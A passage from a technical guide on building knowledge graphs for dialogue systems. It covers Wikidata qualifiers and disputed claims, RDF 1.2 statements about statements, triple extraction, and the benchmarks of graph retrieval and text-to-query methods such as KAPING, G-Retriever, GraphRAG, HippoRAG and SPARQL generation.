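Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, found that about 20% of Wikidata's statements had qualifiers in January 2025, and sorted the 300 most important qualifiers by what they do. Some only add detail, so the statement is still true if a system drops them. For example, the qualifier "39" on the statement that Jimmy Carter held the office of US president adds that he was the thirty-ninth.

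Other qualifiers change the meaning of a triple. Wikidata lists a German web address as IBM's official website, with a qualifier that limits this to Germany. It names Constantine of Preslav as the creator of the Cyrillic script, with the qualifier "hypothesis". If a system drops that qualifier, it will assert a hypothesis as a fact. A boiling point makes little sense without the pressure. A builder can use this classification to list the qualifiers that must accompany their triple.

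Wikidata editors can record disagreement with the qualifier "statement disputed by", which names the person or organisation that disputes a claim. They also rank claims, giving "preferred" to the most current value or the one that best represents consensus and leaving the others at "normal". They mark claims that were never right, such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos, as "deprecated" instead of deleting them, which warns other editors not to add them again. Mont Blanc's 2001 height of 4,810.40 metres should keep its normal rank because it was correct for its date.

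Wikidata editors can also record that a value doesn't exist or isn't known. They mark Elizabeth I's children as "no value" because she had none, and Shakespeare's date of birth as "unknown value" because nobody knows it. An empty field may just mean that nobody has looked.

Editors seldom use these tools to record disagreement, though. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* found that Wikidata records debates over who made a work for only 0.4% of visual artworks, compared with 8.5% in the RKD images collection, a Dutch art catalogue. Some difference is expected because the RKD deliberately collects rejected attributions, but this one is very large. Of 12.85 million Wikidata statements about visual artworks, 111,641 had a qualifier expressing uncertainty, and all but 3,988 of those were "circa", which mostly marks an approximate date.

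The researchers suspect that the tools are too confusing. They found 419 values for one of the qualifiers that express uncertainty, and near-synonyms such as "allegation" and "allegedly". A builder starting a new graph would do better with a short, fixed list of labels. A Wikidata statement with no sign of dispute should enter that graph as "not assessed", because a missing qualifier is very weak evidence of agreement.

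### What the simplified triples leave out

Wikidata's data comes in two versions, called the "full dump" and the "truthy dump" in Wikimedia's *RDF binding*. The full dump contains every statement. For each relation of each item, the truthy dump contains only the preferred values, or the normal ones if none are preferred, each written as a bare triple from item to value. According to Wikimedia's *TruthyStatementRdfBuilder*, the truthy dump leaves out all ranks, qualifiers and references, along with every deprecated or lower-ranked value.

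These triples are much easier to query. A one-line query returns Canada's population, whereas a query on the full version is longer because it has to go through the statement node, but it can also return the date.

The simplification does little harm for some statements. Wikidata attributes the painting *Madonna with the Blue Diadem* to Gianfrancesco Penni with preferred rank, and to Raphael with normal rank. The simplified version keeps only Penni. A system using it can name the accepted painter, but it can't explain why an old book lists Raphael.

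A worse case is Giacomo Balla's painting *Abstract Speed + Sound*, which Wikidata records as *possibly* part of a triptych. The statement has normal rank and "possibly" is only a qualifier, so the simplified version drops the qualifier and states that the painting is part of a triptych. Similarly, when a disputed claim has normal rank and no competing claim has preferred rank, the software exports the claim without the name of whoever disputes it.

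A builder who wants to separate facts from disputes should load the full statements. If these are too bulky to search, the system can search the simplified triples and then fetch the full statement for each triple it uses.

### Statements about statements

A builder who makes a new graph in RDF has several ways to attach a source or a dispute to a triple.

With named graphs, the builder puts triples into separate graphs, names each one, and then writes further triples about that name. For example, triples from French official maps could go into one graph and those from Italian maps into another. This works well for large batches from one source. Nanopublications apply the same idea to a single claim. A nanopublication puts the claim in one small named graph, its provenance in a second, and the package's publisher and publication date in a third. Other people can cite that one claim or publish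 another nanopublication that contradicts it.

A weakness of named graphs is that RDF does not specify whether the triples inside them are asserted. A French graph and an Italian graph can contradict each other without any problem while they are separate, but if a program merges them, the result asserts both positions and no longer shows whose they were.

RDF 1.2 adds a more direct method, which lets one triple be the object of another without being asserted. In W3C's example, Bob claims that Alice's family name is Liddell. The graph records that Bob made this claim, but it would assert that the name is Liddell only if the triple about the name also appeared by itself. Earlier versions could also describe a triple without asserting it, but this took four extra triples, so many people avoided it.

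W3C published RDF 1.2 as a Candidate Recommendation on 7 April 2026. At that stage, a specification has had wide review and W3C is collecting experience from implementers. The latest finished version was still RDF 1.1. A builder should check that the chosen database can store triples inside triples before relying on the feature.

### The summit of Mont Blanc as data

As a bare triple, the French position on the summit is:

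(Mont Blanc summit, country, France)

In RDF 1.2, the builder can record the same claim with its source and the dispute. The names that start with a colon are the builder's own:

```
:claim1 rdf:reifies <<( :MontBlancSummit :country :France )>> .
:claim1 :claimedBy  :France .
:claim1 :disputedBy :Italy .
:claim1 :source     :IGNNote2015 .
:claim1 :status     :disputedClaim .
:claim1 :assessedOn "2026-12-01"^^xsd:date .
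```

:claim2 rdf:reifies <<( :FranceItalyBorder :crosses :MontBlancSummit )>> .
:claim2 :claimedBy  :Italy .
:claim2 :disputedBy :France .
:claim2 :status     :disputedClaim .
```

The first line gives the name "claim1" to the claim that the summit is in France. The triple inside the double brackets appears nowhere else, so the graph does not assert it. The graph does assert the lines below, which record the undisputed facts that France makes the claim and Italy rejects it. The data therefore separates the disputed claim from the facts about the dispute.

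Italy's claim still needs a source, preferably an Italian document. A third-party source can support the label "disputed". According to The Connexion's *Is Mont Blanc in France or does it belong to Italy?*, some official Swiss maps mark the area as disputed territory.

When the claim is stored this way, a system that searches only for asserted triples will find no country for the summit and may tell the user that it has no answer. The system therefore has to search the unasserted claims as well.

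In Wikidata's format, an editor could write two statements of equal rank:

(Mont Blanc summit, country, France) [statement disputed by: Italy]

(Mont Blanc summit, country, Italy) [statement disputed by: France]

The simplified version would turn these into two bare triples, one for each country. A language model given both would reasonably answer that the summit lies in both countries, which is Italy's position. If the editor had given France the preferred rank, the simplified version would contain only France's position. Either way, the system's answer would favor one country's position without anyone having decided that it should.

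### Extracting triples from documents

Few builders can enter a whole graph by hand, so many use a language model to turn documents into triples. Microsoft's GraphRAG, for example, builds a graph from a collection of documents this way. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A program cuts the document into passages.
2. It gives each passage to the model with a list of the entity types and relations the builder wants, and asks for triples in a fixed format.
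3. It matches the names in the triples to entities and merges duplicates.
4. It stores the triples in the graph.

Suppose a newspaper article about X-Men 2 contains the sentence "The critic calls it the best superhero film of the decade." Because the builder has asked for facts about films and the format has only three slots, the model may return (X-Men 2, is, best superhero film of the decade). This drops the word "calls", which marked the claim as the critic's opinion. The model can also drop "denies", "expects" or "if", and the result can then mean the opposite of the original sentence.

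Merging duplicate triples can make a claim look better supported than it is. If ten articles quote the same critic, the program finds ten copies of the triple, which a builder could mistake for ten independent sources.

A better format gives the model somewhere to put the speaker. For the sentence about X-Men 2, the record could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Speaker | The critic, by name if the article gives it |
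| What the speaker does | Judges (other options: states, denies, predicts, asks) |
| Content | X-Men 2, best film of the decade in, superhero genre |
| Exact words | "calls it the best superhero film of the decade" |
| Source | Article, passage and date |
| Label | Opinion |

When a sentence names no speaker, the document's author counts as the speaker. For example, if a Swiss broadcaster mentions in passing that the summit of Mont Blanc lies on the border, the graph records this as the broadcaster's claim and labels it "not assessed". The claim becomes an asserted triple only if someone applies the decision procedure and finds that the competent sources agree.

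The model may fill in the extra fields incorrectly. The builder can test this by running the extraction on a hundred sentences from the documents that contain verbs such as "calls", "claims" and "denies", and counting how often it records the right speaker. Storing the exact words lets a person or a second program check any record against its source sentence.

### Storing opinions as opinions

Users ask for opinions, though some builders would prefer to leave them out of the graph. For example, someone choosing a hotel wants to know whether the breakfast is good, and no official record contains the answer.

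The eleventh Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11), a research competition, included a task built around such questions. The users in its dialogues were looking for hotels and restaurants, and the organisers supplied customer reviews alongside frequently asked questions. A competing system had to detect when a user's question called for this material, select the relevant pieces, and write a reply that reflected what the reviewers thought, including any disagreement between them.

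The competition supplied the reviews as text. To put similar material in a graph, the builder can make each judgement an entity and attach the details to it. The hotel and the reviews below are invented:

| Record | About | Aspect | Judgement | Reviewer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Hotel A | Breakfast | Good | Guest 1 | May 2026 |
| R2 | Hotel A | Breakfast | Poor | Guest 2 | June 2026 |
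| R3 | Hotel A | Breakfast | Good | Guest 3 | August 2026 |

These records show what each guest thought of the breakfast, not whether it is good. The system can count them and report that two of the three guests who mentioned the breakfast liked it, which is a checkable fact about the reviews. If the builder stored only the majority view, as (Hotel A, breakfast, good), the graph would lose the second guest's opinion and present a matter of taste as a property of the hotel.

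People who write reviews are not a random sample of guests, and three reviews are very few, so the builder should store the number of reviews with the result. The builder should also store their dates, because the hotel may have changed its cook since. If a guest writes "There is no lift", the builder should store this as that guest's claim until someone checks it, and not count it as a negative opinion.

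### Keeping what the user said apart from what is established

The conversation is another source of statements. If a user says the summit of Mont Blanc is in Italy, the system needs to store this claim to follow the next question, but it should not repeat it to other users as fact.

Jokinen and Traum present a design for this that draws on Jokinen's work with Graham Wilcock. It uses a different graph for each purpose:

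- The domain graph holds knowledge about the world, such as mountains, restaurants and hotels.
- The dialogue graph holds who said what, and when.
- The document graph records which documents the information is based on.

If a source turns out to be unreliable, the builder can follow its links in the document graph to every claim that depends on it.

The dialogue graph has four layers: the dialogue, its turns, the propositions in each turn, and the entities in each proposition. The system adds turns one by one, recording the time of each, and a language model then extracts the propositions and entities. A separate step links entities in the conversation to the domain graph, such as "the summit" to Mont Blanc's summit. This lets the system look up what the domain graph has about the summit without copying the user's claim into that graph.

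The dialogue graph also records whether the speakers have accepted each proposition. This is called conversational grounding, and it doesn't show that the proposition is true. If the user says that the summit is in Italy and the system replies "Okay, and do you want to climb it?", the proposition may count as accepted in the conversation, but it is still disputed in the domain graph. If a builder uses one field called "grounded" for both acceptance and factual support, the system could easily treat a polite reply as evidence for the claim.

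However, users are competent sources about some things. Jokinen and Traum quote a conversation in which a user asks the system what it has learnt about her, and it answers that she is planning a trip to Naples and is interested in historical sites. She knows her own plans best, so the system can rely on her word, but it should keep such information private and delete it if she asks.

*Bridging Information Gaps in Dialogues With Grounded Exchanges Using Knowledge Graphs* (Schneider, Machner and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models can track what two speakers have accepted. It used 26 conversations in which one person asked another about a table of data, such as a list of German nature parks. At 127 points in these conversations, the researchers recorded which items both speakers had accepted so far. For each point, the models received the conversation up to then and every item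 that came up in the whole conversation, and had to pick out the accepted ones.

The best model, GPT-4o with three worked examples, exactly matched the researchers' record 42 times out of 127. In 31% of cases it included values that didn't belong, and in 28% it missed some. The models often added items that the speakers accepted only later in the conversation. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better, but the task was easier than a real conversation because the models only had to choose from a list. The dialogue graph should therefore keep the original words of each turn, so that the system can check them or ask the user when the extracted version looks doubtful.

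## Matching a turn of dialogue to facts in the graph

Suppose two people are chatting about the actress Diane Lane and one types "what else stars her?" Wikidata lists many of her films, but a search for these four words won't find them, because the message doesn't contain her name. A system first has to work out who "her" is and which relation the user means.

To develop most methods for fetching facts from a graph, researchers used single questions, such as "Where did Alex Chilton die?", which name the entity and make the relation clear. Messages in a conversation often do neither. *Improving Factuality for Dialogue Response Generation via Graph-Based Augmentation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a conversation that moves from the boxer Wladimir Klitschko to the actress Hayden Panettiere, the television series Nashville and the film A Bug's Life within five messages. In the last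 message, the speaker says only that "she" voiced a character in "that".

People also leave words out. After "How high is Mont Blanc?", the message "And Elbrus?" names a new entity, and the user expects the system to carry over the relation.

Changes of topic make it hard to decide how much of the conversation to use in a search. A system that uses only the last message can't resolve a pronoun such as "she", but one that uses the whole conversation may fetch Klitschko's boxing titles after the speakers have moved on. In tests on conversations about tables of data, Schneider and colleagues found that models often misclassified requests for clarification as changes of topic, as when one user was only checking what the column "category" meant.

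### From "what else stars her?" to an answer

Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with the Diane Lane exchange. It has four steps:

1. A language model goes through the conversation turn by turn, notes what each pronoun refers to, and replaces it. The message becomes "What else stars Diane Lane?"
2. An entity linking program matches the name "Diane Lane" to the entity for the actress, and the system collects the triples that contain her. In Wikidata these include (Man of Steel, cast member, Diane Lane), along with others about her birthplace and occupation.
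3. A second model estimates the probability that each triple is relevant to the conversation, and the system keeps the most probable ones. Triples about films should now come first.
4. The system adds these triples to the conversation, and a language model writes the reply.

The researchers used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, for the first and third steps. They trained it on examples that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated, about 35,000 for rewriting and 29,000 for judging relevance.

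The sample answer still mistakenly lists "Martha Kent" among Lane's films. Martha Kent is Superman's adoptive mother, whom Lane plays in Man of Steel. Better rewriting would not have helped, because the system had already found the right actress. The mistake probably arose because graphs link actors to characters as well as to films. In Chen and colleagues' example about Panettiere, the triple (Dot, voice actor, Hayden Panettiere) does not identify Dot as a character. A builder could prevent the error by storing each entity's type with the triple and keeping only films when the user asks for films.

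The word "else" means that the system should leave out the film the speakers have just discussed, but the rewritten question doesn't name that film. The model that writes the reply therefore needs both the earlier conversation and the rewritten question.

### Mistakes in rewriting and entity linking

Two people rated 100 of the rewritten messages, giving 1 for good, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for bad. The ratings averaged 0.93 and 0.95 on the two dialogue collections that Chen and colleagues used. In one bad case, the model left "that city" unchanged although the speakers had just mentioned Redwood City. In a neutral case, a speaker recommended two novels by Fannie Flagg and then mentioned "the book", and the model picked one of them.

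A leading model of 2026 would have little trouble working out what "that city" refers to. But the conversation doesn't make clear which novel the speaker meant by "the book", so even a stronger model could only make a better guess. The system should ask the user in such cases.

Rewriting errors are also hard to notice. In a review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a system with a badly rewritten question still returns an answer, but the answer is worse and nothing shows where the information was lost. Storing the original message next to the rewritten one at least lets a person find the error later.

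After rewriting the question, the system must still link each name to the right entity. "Nashville" could be the city, a 1975 film or the television series. An entity linking program finds the name in the text, lists the entities that go by it, and scores how well each one fits the context. In the Panettiere conversation, "watched" rules out the city and "show" favours the series. The program needs the surrounding conversation to make this choice, so a rewritten question containing only the name may not be enough.

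*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) measured how many answers can be lost when entities are linked automatically. On Mintaka, a set of complex questions about Wikidata, the triples directly attached to the correct entities contained the answer to 40% of the questions. With an automatic linker, the figure fell to 22%. A current linker could lose fewer answers than the one tested, which dates from 2022, but turns in a conversation are harder to link than the complete, single questions in Mintaka.

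### Ranking triples by similarity

KAPING, the method that Baek and colleagues introduced, ranks triples without any training. It collects every triple attached to an entity in the question and writes each one out as text, such as "(Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen)". A sentence encoder then turns the question and each triple into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of this is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector $q$ and the triple's vector $t$:

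$$\cos(q,t)=\frac{q\cdot t}{\|q\|\,\|t\|}$$

KAPING puts the ten most similar triples in front of the question and passes everything to the language model.

Popular entities have so many triples that some selection is necessary. In WebQSP, a set of questions written for Freebase, 27% of the questions involved more than 1,000 triples. Adding the wrong triples can lower accuracy. On a version of WebQSP matched to Wikidata, the largest GPT-3 model answered 67.6% of the questions correctly with no triples, 60.6% with ten random triples about the right entities, and 69.6% with the ten triples KAPING selected. Averaged over eleven models, most of them much smaller, KAPING raised accuracy from 32.9% to 50.7%. All of these models are now obsolete, but the results suggest that retrieval helps least when a model can already answer correctly without it. A strong current model would therefore probably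 gain little on questions about famous people.

The method suits questions that name an entity and ask for something one relation away, like Alex Chilton's place of death. It often misses answers more than one relation away. When Baek and colleagues also included triples two steps away, the share of Mintaka questions with an answer among the candidates rose from 40% to 62%, but the encoder had many more irrelevant triples to rank.

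Similar wording can mislead KAPING even when the answer is only one step away in the graph. For the request "Could you recommend some movies staring Chiaki Kuriyama?", Chen and colleagues report that KAPING's top triples gave her first name and her occupations, such as model and singer. Their own trained ranker put films first, starting with Kill Bill Volume 1. When KAPING fails like this, the language model may give a reply that is true but useless, or name a film from its parametric knowledge that only appears to come from the graph.

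A fixed cut-off can also drop one side of a dispute. If the graph stores the French and Italian claims to Mont Blanc's summit separately, the ten highest-scoring triples may include only one. Whenever the system selects a disputed claim, it should also fetch the competing claim and the label that marks the dispute, whatever their similarity scores.

### Choosing a connected subgraph

Ranking triples separately can also break an answer path. For example, the path for "Which other superhero films did the director of X-Men 2 make?" runs through Bryan Singer, but his name doesn't appear in the question or resemble anything in it. An encoder may therefore rank both of the necessary triples low.

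He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, dealt with this by selecting a connected piece of the graph. Their system first finds the $k$ entities and $k$ relations most similar to the question and gives them prizes: $k$ for the best match, $k-1$ for the next, and so on down to 1. Everything else gets zero. It then looks for the connected subgraph $S$ with the highest total:

$$S^*=\underset{S\subseteq G,\ S\text{ connected}}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{n\in V_S}\text{prize}(n)+\sum_{e\in E_S}\text{prize}(e)-|E_S|\,C_e$$

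Here $V_S$ and $E_S$ are the subgraph's entities and the links between them, and $C_e$ is a fixed penalty for each link. This is the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem. Solving it exactly can take a very long time on a large graph, so G-Retriever uses a fast approximate method.

In this example of the formula, with invented prizes and costs, X-Men 2 has a prize of 3, Superman Returns has 2, and the entity for the occupation "film director" has 1. Bryan Singer and the distributor 20th Century Fox have no prizes and, for simplicity, neither do the links. The table shows a subgraph growing one entity at a time.

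| Entities in the subgraph | Prizes | Links | Total if $C_e=0.5$ | Total if $C_e=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Men 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | **3** |
| … and Bryan Singer | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| … and Superman Returns | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| … and film director | 6 | 3 | **4.5** | 1.5 |
| … and 20th Century Fox | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At the lower cost, the system includes Singer, although he has no prize, because the path to Superman Returns goes through him. It also includes the harmless fact that Singer is a film director and leaves out the distributor. At the higher cost, the best subgraph contains only X-Men 2, so the language model receives no facts about the director.

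On WebQSP, this selection cut the average graph from 1,371 entities to 18, and its text from about 100,000 tokens to 610. He and colleagues report that the subgraph contained the answer for 70.49% of questions, compared with 60.81% for KAPING's triples. They also give 70.49% as the share of questions the system answered correctly, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The number of prizes mattered little. Accuracy rose from 69.8% with $k=3$ to 72.5% with $k=10$, then fell to 70.4% with $k=20$ as irrelevant material entered the subgraph.

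G-Retriever suits questions that connect several things through an entity the user hasn't named. Its failures can be harder to spot than KAPING's, because a connected subgraph looks like a coherent explanation even when its links are wrong. *AGRAG* (2025) gives a medical example using a related method, which looks for the tree with the lowest total weight that connects the matched entities. The tree contains only two triples about the kidney, and a model given them would probably answer "Tumors", which is wrong. The tree omits the triples needed for the right answer because they would have increased that weight.

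Researchers still use G-Retriever's selection, but increasingly as a first pass. *Align-GRAG* (2025) refines the selected subgraph, and *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) adds a trained retriever that selects from it. This addresses a limitation He and colleagues acknowledged in G-Retriever, whose own retriever isn't trained. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) still uses the tree selection in its version of G-Retriever.

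### Searching graphs built from documents

KAPING and G-Retriever need an existing graph, while GraphRAG and HippoRAG use a language model to build one from documents. GraphRAG and HippoRAG use their graphs for quite different kinds of questions.

Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, designed GraphRAG for questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" No single passage contains the answer, so finding the passages most similar to the question doesn't help much. GraphRAG prepares for such questions in advance:

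1. A language model extracts the graph and writes a short description of each entity and relationship.
2. A program divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected entities. It divides these again into smaller communities, until no further division is possible.
3. The model writes a summary of each community, starting with the smallest ones and using their summaries for the larger ones.

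When a user asks a question, the system divides the summaries from one level into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system drops answers that score 0, and the model combines the most helpful of the rest into a final answer.

A language model acting as judge rated GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive and more varied than those of ordinary text retrieval on two collections of around a million tokens each. These are reasonable criteria for a question about themes, but they don't measure whether the answers are true. GraphRAG could be useful for a hotel system whose users ask what guests complain about most, as long as the system gets the counts from the review records.

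GraphRAG is poorly suited to narrow factual questions. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave it a score of 46.9 out of 100 on real search questions, below the 54.9 of the same language model without retrieval. They attribute the low score to errors and irrelevant text in the generated summaries. When a claim is disputed, the model may also merge the claim and its denial into one summary sentence without attributing either to a speaker. GraphRAG also merges entities that have exactly the same name, which could combine Nashville the city with Nashville the series. A reply may therefore sound well informed even though the user cannot trace a particular detail to its source.

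*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) looks for entities that connect the things in a question. Its example is "Which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's?" Many passages mention Stanford and many others mention Alzheimer's, but perhaps none mentions both and the right person.

HippoRAG extracts the two entities from the question, finds them in the graph, and spreads relevance outwards with Personalized PageRank, which can be pictured as a random walk. Suppose the graph links Stanford to four professors and Alzheimer's to two researchers, and Thomas Südhof is in both groups. A walker starts at Stanford or Alzheimer's with equal probability and follows one random link. It reaches each of the other Stanford professors with probability 1/8, the other Alzheimer's researcher with probability 1/4, and Südhof with probability 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8.

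The full algorithm lets the walk continue, but half the time it sends the walker back to the starting entities, so that the walk stays near them. The final probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ satisfy

$$\mathbf{p}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{s}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,W\mathbf{p}$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ contains the starting probabilities and $W$ moves the probability at each entity to its neighbours. HippoRAG gives a starting entity less weight if many passages mention it. It then scores each passage by the probabilities of the entities it mentions, and returns the passages with the highest scores.

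In the Stanford example, HippoRAG ranked Südhof first and two other methods missed him. Across three sets of questions that require several passages, its first five results included 72.9% of the necessary passages. This fell to 59.2% when the researchers replaced the walk with a simpler rule that gave some weight to direct neighbours.

Most of HippoRAG's errors came from extracting the wrong entities or triples. HippoRAG also ignores most of the question's wording. It starts the walk from the same entity for "Who first climbed Mont Blanc?" and "Who owns Mont Blanc?", so it produces the same ranking for both. A user would see passages about the right subject that don't answer the question.

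HippoRAG 2, the 2025 successor, compares the whole question with the triples and has a language model discard the irrelevant ones before the walk begins. It also adds the passages themselves to the graph. In tests by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues on three sets of multi-step questions, it found 87.1% of the necessary passages in its first five results, compared with 74.6% when it matched only entities, as the original version did. The newer version is therefore the better choice for anyone starting with this approach now. But both versions return passages, so a system that separates disputed claims from undisputed ones still has to look up each claim's label in the graph.

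### How much the dialogue method gained

None of these four methods resolves pronouns, so Chen and colleagues tested whether adding that step helps. They used two collections of English dialogues. OpenDialKG, from 2019, contains film and book recommendations and chat about sports and music. The researchers used 9,120 of its samples for training and 1,973 for testing, and replaced its Freebase triples with new ones from Wikidata. HybriDialogue consists of complex questions that its creators split into several turns. It has 4,359 training samples and only 243 test samples.

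The main measure was the dialogue fact score, roughly the percentage of a reply's checkable claims that the evidence supports. The table shows this score for two language models. Google's Flan-T5-XXL received the selected triples as text. Meta's Llama 2 7B also received a numerical representation of the subgraph from a trained graph encoder.

| Language model | Method | OpenDialKG | HybriDialogue |
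|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | No graph | 69.3 | 53.1 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | KAPING | 73.0 | 63.8 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Trained ranking | 76.2 | 66.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Trained ranking and rewriting | 77.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | G-Retriever | 84.8 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Trained ranking, rewriting and graph encoder | 87.7 | 73.0 |

Chen and colleagues report gains over G-Retriever of 3.47% on OpenDialKG and 3.12% on HybriDialogue. The first is a relative gain, equal to 2.94 points. The rise on HybriDialogue was 2.71 points, a relative gain of about 3.9%, so the reported 3.12% doesn't match the paper's results. Removing rewriting from the full system lowered the scores by 1.5 and 2.3 points. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so nobody knows how much of these differences is due to chance.

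A higher fact score doesn't always mean a more useful reply, because the score leaves out claims that the checker could neither confirm nor refute, including opinions. On OpenDialKG, these made up about 59% of the claims in the full system's replies. With Flan-T5-XXL, rewriting reduced their share from 31% to 20%, which may be more valuable to users than the 1.6-point gain in the score.

In the human evaluation, two people rated 50 replies from each system for coherence, fluency and informativeness on a scale from 0 to 2, but they did not rate accuracy. On OpenDialKG, the full system scored 2.00 for coherence but only 0.60 for informativeness, slightly below G-Retriever's 0.71. Both systems apparently produced sensible replies that contained little information.

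One of Chen and colleagues' examples also shows how a relevant triple can give a wrong answer. When a user asked for the population of Montevideo in 2011, the system found (Montevideo, population, 309331) and repeated it. The researchers classed this as a successful selection with clumsy wording. But Uruguay's 2011 census counted about 1.3 million people in the city, so the figure must come from a much earlier date. The system matched the entity and the relation but not the year, which Wikidata keeps in a qualifier.

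The language models in these experiments were already old in 2025, and the way systems search has changed since. Tang and colleagues describe a shift towards letting the language model decide, while it works on an answer, whether to search again and what to search for. Such a system could detect that the population figure has no date and search for the qualifier. They add that a fixed procedure may be more reliable and need less computation for simple questions. The question "what else stars her?" is simple once the system has identified who "her" refers to.

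## Querying the graph and searching it step by step

Suppose a user asks which airline has its base at the airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father and also flies the Embraer 195, a small passenger jet. According to Wikidata the answer is Kenya Airways, and getting there takes four triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret Kenyatta | father | Jomo Kenyatta |
| Jomo Kenyatta International Airport | named after | Jomo Kenyatta |
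| Kenya Airways | airline hub | Jomo Kenyatta International Airport |
| Kenya Airways | item operated | Embraer 195 |

The question names neither the father nor the airport, so G-Retriever and other methods that fetch everything at once can easily miss a link. A system can instead write a database query that describes the whole chain or search the graph one step at a time. Both approaches need a complete question, so in a conversation the system still has to replace pronouns and match names to entities first.

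### One query in full

SPARQL is the standard query language for RDF graphs. The query below asks for the airline, with readable names in place of Wikidata's codes (the code for "father", for instance, is P22):

```
SELECT ?airline WHERE {
  :MargaretKenyatta  :father        ?father .
  ?airport           :namedAfter    ?father .
  ?airline           :airlineHub    ?airport .
  ?airline           :itemOperated  :Embraer195 .
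}
```

Words that start with a question mark are variables. The database looks for values that make all four lines match triples in the graph, and returns the airline. The language model only has to translate the question into this query. The database then finds every match, even if its wording is very different from the question's.

Cypher does the same job for property graphs, whose entities and links have types and can carry values such as dates. It represents each link as an arrow, so the line about the hub becomes `(airline)-[:AIRLINE_HUB]->(airport)`.

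### How generated queries go wrong

Two well-known Kenyans are called Margaret Kenyatta. One was mayor of Nairobi and a daughter of Jomo Kenyatta. The other, Kenya's first lady from 2013 to 2022, married Jomo's son Uhuru and has a different father. If the system puts the first lady's identifier into the query, the query runs without an error and returns no results.

The model can also get a relation wrong. It may invent one that the graph doesn't have, or use a real one backwards. "Airline hub" runs from the airline to the airport, so a query that swaps them matches nothing. Other mistakes do return an answer. If the model used "headquarters location" instead of "airline hub", the query would look for airlines with their head office at the airport, and might return a different airline. In *RouterKGQA*, Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that drafts a chain of relations with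 conditions and converts it into SPARQL. They acknowledge that a chain can lead to an answer in the graph and still have the wrong meaning.

A query may also lack a condition. For example, a query for "Who is the U.S. president?" returns many people unless it limits the date. In their test on Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a set of difficult questions about Freebase, removing all conditions from the queries hardly changed how often the results included a right answer, which stayed at about 88%. But the F1 score, which also falls when a system returns wrong answers alongside the right ones, dropped from 82.1 to 46.6.

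An empty result means only that nothing in the graph matched the query, though it is easy to mistake for "no". There may be no such airline, but the query may also have the wrong identifier or the relation backwards, or an editor may never have entered the triple. An ordinary query also misses disputed claims that the builder has stored without asserting, such as the claims to Mont Blanc's summit.

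RouterKGQA treats an empty result as a failed query. A second, more general model then looks for a chain of relations that exists in the graph. If the full query still fails, the system drops conditions on text first, then those on numbers and dates, then those on entities. This often produces an answer, but to a broader question. Without its last line, the airline query returns every airline with a hub at the airport, so the system should tell the user that it could not confirm the aircraft.

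### How often generated queries are right

*CypherGuard* (2026), a method for repairing Cypher queries, distinguishes executability, the share of queries that run without an error, from execution accuracy, the share that return exactly the right result. The query about the wrong Margaret Kenyatta would count toward executability but not execution accuracy.

Leading models now write queries that rarely fail to run. *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (2026) reports the share of queries that ran for eleven groups of questions from two benchmarks. Depending on the group, it was 91% to 100% for GPT-5.5 and 87% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.7. A specially trained model with only 0.8 billion parameters also reached at least 91% in every group. These figures don't measure how many of the answers were right.

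Accuracy is lower. In the TEXT2SPARQL competition of 2026, the winning system scored about 0.72 to 0.74 out of 1 on English questions about DBpedia, 0.78 to 0.79 on Spanish ones, and 0.85 to 0.86 on English questions about a company's data. The system gives the language model a compact description of what the database contains, according to *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (2026). Its F1 score on the Spanish questions was 59% higher than the runner-up's, so the runner-up scored only about 0.5.

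Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, to draft the chain and its conditions. On WebQSP, the easier set of Freebase questions, the draft had the right structure for 85.8% of questions but was right in every detail for only 69.7%. So for about one question in six, the structure was right but a name or value was wrong. On CWQ the figures were 75.6% and 54.6%. A current large model would make fewer such errors, but no model can recall an identifier that wasn't in its training data, so a system should look identifiers up rather than rely on the model to recall them.

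A model's results on public tests are also a poor guide to how well it will query a private graph. *PIPE-Cypher* (2026) argues that an organisation needs to know whether a model can handle the labels, values and relationship directions in the organisation's own graph, and generates test questions from that graph. If the graph has labels such as "disputed claim", some of those questions should have disputed answers, because public benchmarks are unlikely to use the same labels.

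### Planning a path and then following it

In *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a plan that is simpler than a query because it consists only of relations, such as "married to, then father of" for the question "Who is the child of Alice?" A program follows these relations through the graph, and the model answers from the paths the program finds.

One of their test questions asks what type of government the country with the Northern District has. It takes two steps:

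1. From Northern District, the program follows the relation from a district to its country and reaches Israel.
2. From Israel, it follows the relation to a form of government and reaches "parliamentary system".

ChatGPT, without the graph, asked which country the user meant.

In the method's formula, $q$ is the question, $G$ the graph, $a$ an answer and $z$ a plan:

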